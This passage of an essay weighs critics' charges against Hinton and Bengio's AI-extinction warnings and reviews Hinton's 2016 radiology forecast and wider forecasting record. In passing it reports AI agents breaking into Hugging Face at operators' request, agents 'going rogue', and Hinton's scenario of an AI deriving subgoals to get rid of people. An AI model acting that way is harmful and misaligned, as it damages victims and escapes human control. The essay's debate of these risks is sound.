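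LeCun was still explaining the split in 2026. The Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) has a segment on why he and the other two laureates diverged. It summarises his view that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. That is a claim about machines, and it can be tested. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face are some evidence against it, since hacking a company normally takes some planning.

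He also objected in the *Time* interview that being intelligent does not make a creature want to dominate others. His example was orangutans, which are clever but solitary and have no wish to rule anyone. He thinks the urge to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies. But Hinton's argument does not need the machine to have such an urge. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports the version Hinton gave in September 2026, in which an AI system given an ordinary goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

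### What Bengio says changed his mind

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Fortune (2023) repeated the word the same day. Bengio says he never used it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he wrote to correct the record, he says he told the BBC it was emotionally "challenging" for people who had built their identity around doing something useful for humanity. He then describes how his views changed.

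Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood its argument for AI risk, but he still thought the danger was remote because he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, however, he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, probably because of more computing power and data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method meant to give AI that ability. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

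He signed the letter asking for a pause, began reading AI safety research, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He writes that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to neglect the ways people could misuse his research.

Critics can also find support in the essay. Bengio writes about his fear for his small grandchild and says cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking. A reader could reasonably give a little less weight to his judgement of how large the risk is for that reason. But he argues that emotion mostly pushes AI researchers towards discounting the risk, because people want to believe their work does good and prefer arguments that support that belief. He says he looked away from the danger himself for years.

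### What the regret can explain

The scientists do express regret, so the critics are partly right about the facts. It is less clear how much regret Hinton feels, and reports have sometimes overstated it. The *New York Times* wrote that a part of him regretted his life's work, while Fortune (2023) wrote simply that he regretted it. He told Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator*, "I don't really have regrets", explaining that going into AI had been "a wise decision at the time".

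Hinton drew the distinction most carefully in a December 2025 interview, reported in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025). He said people feel guilty regret when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong. He does not feel it, because he had expected AI to be mainly good, and he would do the same again with the same knowledge. He does regret that AI is arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn to live with it. By November 2026 he sounded gloomier, and TechRadar took its headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*, from his words.

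The December interview also counts against Andreessen's theory. A man confessing in order to claim credit would probably play up his own role, but Hinton said that without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two", and that stories crediting one person with a scientific advance are nearly always nonsense. Calling this false modesty would mean that nothing Hinton said could count against the theory, because boasting and modesty would both be treated as proof of vanity.

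The guilt charge also probably reverses the order of events. A scientist would feel guilty about the extinction AI might cause only if he already believed in the danger, so that guilt cannot be the source of his belief. If the danger is real, one would expect a decent person who helped create it to feel regret. Guilt could still make a scientist speak more often or more dramatically, so a listener might discount his tone.

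Guilt also does not explain why the three laureates disagree. LeCun did as much as the other two to create the technology, but he does not warn of catastrophe. Bengio's mood has also changed with his view of the technical problem. Fortune (2026) reports that he felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how to fix it, and grew more optimistic after finding a line of research that he thinks might work. Finding that research would not have eased remorse about the past.

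### Old age

Critics mostly imply, rather than state, that age is the problem. Whittaker's "autumn-years" belittles Hinton's warning as something a man does late in life, but she does not say that his mind has declined. Andreessen, Kampmark and LeCun do not bring up his age in the passages quoted above. Cruder remarks about age may be common on social media, though nobody seems to have counted them.

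Age is a poor explanation for the warnings. LeCun, the sceptic among the laureates, is younger than Hinton but nearly four years older than Bengio, and both of them have issued warnings. In his mid-seventies, Hinton gave up an assumption he had held for most of his career, whereas the familiar complaint about ageing scientists, usually traced to the physicist Max Planck, is that they cling to old ideas until they die.

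Age would matter if it had left him out of touch. He told Zhao at 77 that he was "a bit old" for research and now saw his mission as warning people, so he no longer works with new systems every day as a working researcher does. A critic could look for signs of this, such as claims about what models can do that are two years out of date, or confusion about how companies train them. His failed forecast about radiologists would not be evidence, because he made it in 2016, at 68.

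His recent account of how AI agents behave shows no such slip. In September 2026, the month he briefed US senators on AI, he said that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", according to Ma. LeCun similarly says that the agents behind the summer's break-ins did what their operators had asked.

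## The charge of hype and self-interest, and the record of who gains

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of gaining from the alarm. This charge is easier to check than one about guilt, since shares, jobs and grants are often documented. It combines four claims that need different evidence: that the warnings advertise the product, that they bring in regulation that shuts out rivals, that they raise the speaker's own standing, and that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The head of an AI company could gain in all four ways, while a professor with no product could gain mainly in standing. Yet critics have often applied the charge against executives to professors unchanged.

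### Advertising the product

A warning that AI could end humanity can also serve as a sales pitch, because a system that powerful could presumably do a company's routine work too. LeCun has made this claim about executives. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports his advice not to listen to chief executives, who he said have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was mainly responding to forecasts of mass unemployment, but he also complained that talk of extinction was making some high-school students depressed.

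Huang was vaguer. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that the people spreading such fears must have "ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him admitting that he did not know what their motives were. The closest he came to naming one was to claim that they want "to be relieved of the laws we do have", without saying which laws. He may have meant competition law, which rivals could break by agreeing to slow down together. But the proposals that Hong attributes to Amodei, which include independent safety evaluators and common standards, would put the companies under more supervision.

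Both men were talking about company chiefs. Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, thinks the theory fails even for them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues first that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of Grace's survey, in which, by his account, over half of the 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. He also cites people who left the industry. Greed is a poor explanation for the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected that refusing could cost him $2 million in shares.

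Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey does not quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned". Still, anyone who attributes the fear to corporate interests has to explain why so many outsiders share it. Alexander is also careless about the two laureates, Hinton and Bengio. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. He also says that Bengio regretted his life's work, but the *New York Times* had reported that about Hinton.

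He next argues that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

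These dates rule out the theory that Amodei and Altman invented the danger to sell a product. They are consistent with a weaker theory, that executives emphasize a sincere belief more, or use it to support more convenient policies, once doing so helps the business.

Some critics also doubt that the warnings are sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, asks whether the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they do, the essay argues, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to the executives. They usually answer that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to a rival, but that belief also serves the company's interests. The challenge does not apply to Bengio,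 who had said that current systems were nowhere near posing such a risk.

Alexander also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a reason to agree in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which is that a company that stoked fear would probably bring regulation on itself sooner. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody bought cigarettes for what made them deadly, whereas the same abilities could make AI both dangerous and useful.

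Swoboda and colleagues have better evidence against the charge in OpenAI's conduct. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that profits from alarm has little reason to stop such reports. They also address the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the question of self-interest applies to this paper too, but anyone can check the complaint and the funding figures.

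### Shutting out competitors

The claim about regulation has a longer history. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops closed. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, using Prohibition as his example. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and from open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

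Andreessen thinks the bootleggers tend to win. His evidence is a single example he chose himself, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks then grew much larger. This is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate. A month later he repeated the charge against "big companies" on his firm's podcast. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports that when Fortune asked which companies he meant, the firm declined to say.

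In late October 2023, leading researchers argued with one another over the same charge. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider reported that he worried governments would crush innovation by requiring licences for AI.

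Ng named nobody, but Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) listed people who had "pushed this line", and put Hinton and Bengio alongside Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A charge against companies thus came to cover Hinton, who had resigned from one, and Bengio, who taught at a university.

Hinton responded on X that his departure from Google was a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", because he had left in order to speak freely. LeCun, then at Meta, sided with Ng but accused Hinton and Yoshua Bengio only of "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. He warned that if those people succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. In posts that VentureBeat collected, he also distanced himself from Ng's talk of lying. He thought that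 some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but that they exaggerated the risk and had a superiority complex that made them trust themselves with AI and not the public.

Bengio answered LeCun in an interview a few days later. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he said in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), adding that it was dangerous to rule out the risk without strong evidence. But he shared part of LeCun's concern, calling the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and said governments should listen to independent voices as well as to technology companies.

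The critics' best answer to both Hinton and Alexander is that sincere people can serve corporate interests without meaning to, as LeCun's word "inadvertently" implies. Hinton's resignation and Amodei's early worries are evidence of sincerity, but the Baptists in the theory of Baptists and bootleggers are sincere too. Andreessen writes that "even when the Baptists are right", the bootleggers use them as cover. On this view, Hinton could be honest, independent and even correct about the danger, and his warnings could still enrich the largest companies.

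Some of Hinton's proposals would tend to have that effect. If developers had to prove a system safe before release, as he now proposes, a company with thousands of employees could absorb the cost more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers. He has also opposed releasing the largest models' weights, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. His position is close to the ban on open models that LeCun feared. Other proposals fit the theory less well. In October 2023 Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have required the biggest spenders to divert the most money.

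The argument about regulatory capture would be just as strong against an anonymous author, so it is an objection to a policy and should be answered as one. One answer is to write rules that apply only to the most expensive models, which small developers cannot afford to train anyway. But whether AI is dangerous is a separate question. A town with a corroding bridge may still need inspections even if the largest inspection firm lobbied for them. Andreessen accepts the general point, writing that it is not sufficient to "identify the actors and impugn their motives".

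### What Hinton and Bengio stand to gain

Andreessen wrote that, besides executives, people whose universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them "to foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too, and that experts on AI safety are "paid to be doomers". The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. The record on Hinton and Bengio is full enough to test the charge more directly.

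Hinton made a great deal of money from AI before he began to warn about it. In 2012 he, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, auctioned their new company, and Google bought it for US$44 million, according to Startup Daily. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hinton's share was 40%, or about $17.6 million, and that the three ended the auction while the price was still rising because they preferred to work at Google.

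Hinton gave up a vice president's pay when he left Google, but he had planned to retire anyway, so his resignation is better evidence of independence than of sacrifice. He wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and he did not leave to attack the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He was firmer about the industry as a whole, telling the *New York Times*, as Fortune reported, that companies should not scale up AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

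In her interview with Fast Company, Whittaker suggested that Hinton still had a financial interest in AI, imagining him thinking, "I am invested in many, many AI startups." She did not list any, but he has backed Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and Covariant, a robotics company in which LeCun also invested. In 2024 he became an adviser to CuspAI, which uses AI to search for new materials. At a conference in May 2023, he said he was "sounding the alarm", MIT Sloan reported. When an audience member there asked whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, he said he would, partly because the people at the company were his friends.

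Hinton's shares in Cohere, an AI company, are awkward for someone who warns that AI could end humanity. But they give him a reason to play the danger down, because strict regulation would probably lower their value. Someone who believes the advertising theory would say instead that fear makes AI companies look more valuable. Swoboda and colleagues note that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has publicly criticised the focus on existential risk, which suggests that he does not believe this.

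Bengio stayed at his university when Hinton joined Google and LeCun joined Facebook, but he co-founded a start-up, Element AI, in 2016. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 and took him on as a technical adviser. These ties, like Hinton's, would give him a reason to play down the risks of AI. He also has an interest in people worrying about AI, because his non-profit, LawZero, would struggle to raise more money if they stopped. It started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, some of them linked to effective altruism.

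Bengio signed the pause letter two years before LawZero opened, so his job there cannot have caused his belief, although it is the best example a critic could find for the phrase "paid to be doomers". The job could still affect his judgement now, so a researcher who does not depend on LawZero's funding would be a better source on whether its approach to safe AI will work. Neither Bengio nor Hinton has to publish his shareholdings, so either may have interests that outsiders don't know about.

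Standing is harder to measure. Hinton's warnings have brought him an audience that his research never had, and Bengio's have taken him to the UN Security Council. But both had already won the highest prize in their field, so they needed fame less than most people would. Bengio has also risked his standing within the industry by asking the companies' staff to consider resigning. LeCun has become one of the most quoted people in AI by disagreeing with Hinton and Bengio. Since either opinion brings attention, wanting attention doesn't explain why a scientist would choose the gloomy one.

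### Distraction from present harms

Gebru, the former Google ethics researcher, argued in May 2023 that talk of AI thinking for itself lets companies avoid blame. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, quotes her saying that it "ascribes agency to a tool" instead of to the people who build it for profit. In June, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, she called such talk "a diversion tactic" and said that it came from the people who had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". She then criticized Hinton, saying that he had compared GPT-4 to a beautiful butterfly a few months earlier and now it was suddenly an existential risk. She asked why anyone took such people seriously (Ryan-Mosley, 2023, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*).

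Her remark about billions describes Microsoft and some of the other investors well, but not Hinton or Bengio. She was right that Hinton's change of mind was abrupt. Fortune (2023) quoted him in early May as having told *MIT Technology Review*, "I have suddenly switched my views." But being impressed by a system's abilities is consistent with being afraid of where they might lead.

Other academics had made the same charge against Hinton within two weeks of his resignation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on the problems of today. The most influential version was a *Nature* editorial that June, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that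 the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Ng and Andreessen say that fear of extinction leads to too much regulation, while *Nature*'s editors say that it leads to too little. All of them could be right if the companies wanted strict rules for future systems and lax ones for current products. A critic who argues this should point to proposals that combine the two, and Hinton's and Bengio's do not. The October 2026 letter, for instance, calls for sandboxes, oversight and incident reports for models that companies have already built.

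The charge of distraction also has two parts, a claim about motive and a claim about effect. Anyone who calls the warnings a "tactic" is accusing the speaker of distracting people on purpose, but the warnings could crowd out other problems even if the speaker is honest.

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* on both points. In *Nature and the Machines*, he and the historian Matthew Connelly objected that the editors had wrongly assumed people cannot worry about two things at once (Price and Connelly 2023). In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) then developed a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who want to set a catastrophic risk aside therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to keep studying it. Price argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise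 to meet that burden, but dismissed leading scientists as fearmongers anyway.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay, their own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers there put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that even the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he estimates at one in 10 million, would be too high for AI. He expects organisations under pressure to attack the character and motives of those who warn them, and advises decision-makers to ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

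Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. He answers that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. That answer depends on the estimates being reliable, and AI researchers have no demonstrated skill in making them. *Nature*'s editors could also accept the principle and still say that legislators should spend their limited time first on harms that are certain. Price concedes that limited time and money force us to make choices. He has an interest too, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

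Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi describe three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

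Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

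In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment included the same question and found no drop, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

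The experiments are good evidence that people who read about extinction do not stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence against the views of Gebru and *Nature*'s editors, who were also concerned with newspaper coverage, government funding and parliamentary debate. Participants filled in rating scales, which did not force them to choose between subjects as a minister with limited time must. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

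Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had distracted politicians from AI's current harms. The Biden administration's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement, and California passed laws on deepfakes while the debate about extinction was at its height. They concede that there are some trade-offs, because money spent on one problem does not always help with the other. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, may reduce current harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

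### The sceptics' interests

The critics have interests of their own. In October 2023 LeCun wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He meant his employer, Meta, which was giving its Llama models away. The restrictions on open models that he opposed would have hurt Meta more than almost any other company. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, as Confino pointed out, when he accused unnamed big companies of wanting a cartel. Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024.

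LeCun has since left Meta, but he still has a stake in the question. He now runs AMI Labs, which Alexander describes as a $3 billion AI company. It is built on the idea that language models are a dead end, and it will find investors more easily if they agree. This stake does not explain his doubts about the danger, which are much older than the company, just as Amodei's fears are older than Anthropic. But it is a reason to check his claims about language models against the evidence.

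Huang has the largest financial interest in the dispute. Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world because AI developers buy its chips, and a slowdown of the kind Amodei and Altman have discussed would cut its sales. He grants that safety concerns are legitimate and says the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". But he offered CBS no evidence that could justify the certainty of his 0% figure. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount Huang's figure because he sells the chips. That listener will then have to rely more on people who sell neither, including Bengio and most of the academics in Grace's survey.

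## The charge of failed predictions, and the record on radiology

Huang has also attacked Hinton's record as a forecaster, which is a better criticism than guessing at his motives because anyone can check the record. On 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* asked him on a podcast about Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate. Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," as Constantin reports. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful" because they could frighten young people out of going to college. He said of AI doomers generally, "Their track record is literally horrible."

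Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that until recently people had treated AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. In late November he answered Huang again, after Huang called extinction forecasts irresponsible in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Hinton replied that the irresponsible thing would be to believe in the danger and keep quiet, according to *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (21st Century Business Herald).

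Hinton's answer in the *Guardian* is not quite consistent. If he makes no specific predictions, Huang cannot fault him for failed ones, but Hinton also cannot take credit for predicting rogue agents. It is fairer to count both the predictions Huang faults and the one about rogue agents as forecasts.

The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that Huang had already used a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, as a cautionary tale for executives who predict mass unemployment. Two weeks before the Klein interview, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), which used the same forecast to argue against "AI doomerism" in general.

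### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton made the remark on stage in Toronto at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. He then added a qualification that many later accounts leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

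Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, remembers the "extraordinary confidence" of the statement. Bengio was on stage too, and Gans recalls no pushback from anyone there. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from his prescription that people should stop training radiologists. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on how hospitals work and how much imaging doctors would order, which were outside it.

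The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year deadline in the autumn of 2026. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter proposed a sensible test for the longer deadline, which was whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, setting aside any legal requirement for a trained physician.

### What happened to radiologists

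The number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

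Hinton's advice could have done real damage. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that some centres had backlogs of months, and that such predictions had led at least a few people the resident knew to choose other careers. Training after medical school takes five years or more, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have started to fall in about 2021, during a growing shortage. This gives some support to Huang's complaint that confident forecasts can hurt young people.

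Critics sometimes stretch the example, though. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites the forecast alongside a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton's remark was about the doctors who read the images.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading images is only some of their work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. Demand also grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The law also matters because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

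A machine that reads scans better than a doctor may still not make the doctor redundant. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. If the tool's misses were independent of the radiologists', the two together would miss only 0.5% of nodules (0.05 × 0.10), compared with 5% for the tool alone. The benefit is smaller in practice, because doctors who rely on a tool tend to repeat its mistakes.

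### Can AI read the images better?

AI was beating radiologists on narrow tests by 2017. Mousa describes CheXNet, a model from that year that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since built models that do the same for hundreds of diseases. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with "prescience" on this point, saying that doctors now have AI that matches or exceeds their performance.

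Most of the tools Mousa surveyed detect one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Seven US clinics that adopted an earlier generation of mammogram software around 2000 performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

Regulators have nevertheless cleared many tools. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, counts 1,094 for radiology by the end of 2025, out of 1,430 AI devices across medicine. Clearance proves less than it seems to, because nearly all these devices went through a streamlined process in which the maker mainly has to match a product already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers found registered prospective trials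 for only 0.3% of the radiology tools.

General-purpose chatbots still did badly on hard cases in 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five AI models on 50 difficult images. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. After more than a year of progress that result is out of date, but it came nine years after Hinton's forecast.

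Newer systems come closer to doing the whole job of interpretation. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies. It reads complete examinations, writes the report and compares a patient's scans over time. It did these tasks better than other leading AI models, but that does not establish that it outperforms radiologists. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports a model that scored 0.89 on outside data for detecting prostate cancer. This means that, given one patient with cancer and one without, the model would rate the patient with cancer as more suspicious 89% of the time.

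Experts still disagree about what this evidence shows. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad. On the evidence so far, his five-year forecast was wrong. The ten-year version was right about many individual tasks, but there is little evidence that AI outperforms radiologists across everything they read.

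Even so, radiology does not support Huang's use of "all", because Hinton's prediction was half right. In The Decoder's summary of Huang's cautionary tale, the technology worked as Hinton expected, but the shortage of radiologists persisted.

### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has admitted the mistake several times, but his accounts differ slightly. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to read most medical images, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. In another interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he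 said his timing had been off by a factor of about three, which would move the predicted date from 2021 to 2031.

The defence that he was thinking only about image analysis fits his claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", but image analysis alone would have given him no grounds for telling hospitals to stop training them.

Hinton was franker in June 2026, when he named two mistakes in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had not realised that demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people buy many more when the price falls, so faster reading leads to more scans rather than fewer radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job, because he took a former student as the model for the whole profession. That student, who "didn't particularly like people", had become a radiologist and did nothing but interpret scans.

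He also played down the occasion, calling it "just a lecture at a hospital". He did say something similar at a hospital, as he mentioned on stage in 2016, but the famous version was filmed at a public conference. He told Big Technology that there were "of the order of a hundred" approved AI systems for interpreting scans. More than a thousand had already been approved for radiology, though some of those do things other than interpret scans, so his figure was probably years out of date. A critic who thinks he has lost touch could fairly cite this error, even if it understated his own case.

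Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", with radiologists consulted in a few tricky cases. Unlike his 2016 forecast, this one has no date, so it cannot be proven wrong. The resident in The New Republic had complained that predictions of the profession's end "can always be updated".

### The rest of Hinton's record

Hinton has made other forecasts and professional bets since the 1980s. Not all had a deadline, and some are matters of judgement.

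- 1980s to 2012: He stayed with neural networks through decades when most AI researchers preferred other methods, and the image-recognition contest of 2012 proved him right. This is his biggest success, although persistence looks like foresight only when it pays off.
- 2009: He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's graphics chips, by his own account in a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, also notes how early he saw that chips sold for video games suited neural networks. Huang's company owes much of its fortune to that being correct.
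- May 2015: He told the *Guardian* that computers would have common sense within a decade. By 2025 chatbots could hold an ordinary conversation and answer most everyday questions, so this was largely right, depending on what counts as common sense.
- November 2015: The *New Yorker* quoted him as expecting human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He abandoned that view in 2023 as much too slow.
- 2016: Radiology, mostly wrong.
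- 2017: He told Axios he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the training method he had helped to popularise, and that researchers should start again. That was wrong, at least so far, since engineers trained the language models that followed with backpropagation. Capsule networks, the design he proposed that year to improve on LeCun's, never caught on.
- May 2023: He warned in the *New York Times* about companies letting AI systems run the code they write. Agents now do this routinely, and in the summer of 2026 some of them broke into Hugging Face. He was right about the direction but gave no date or probability, so the forecast earns less credit than a precise one would.
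- May 2023: He wrote on Twitter that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". That period does not begin until 2028.

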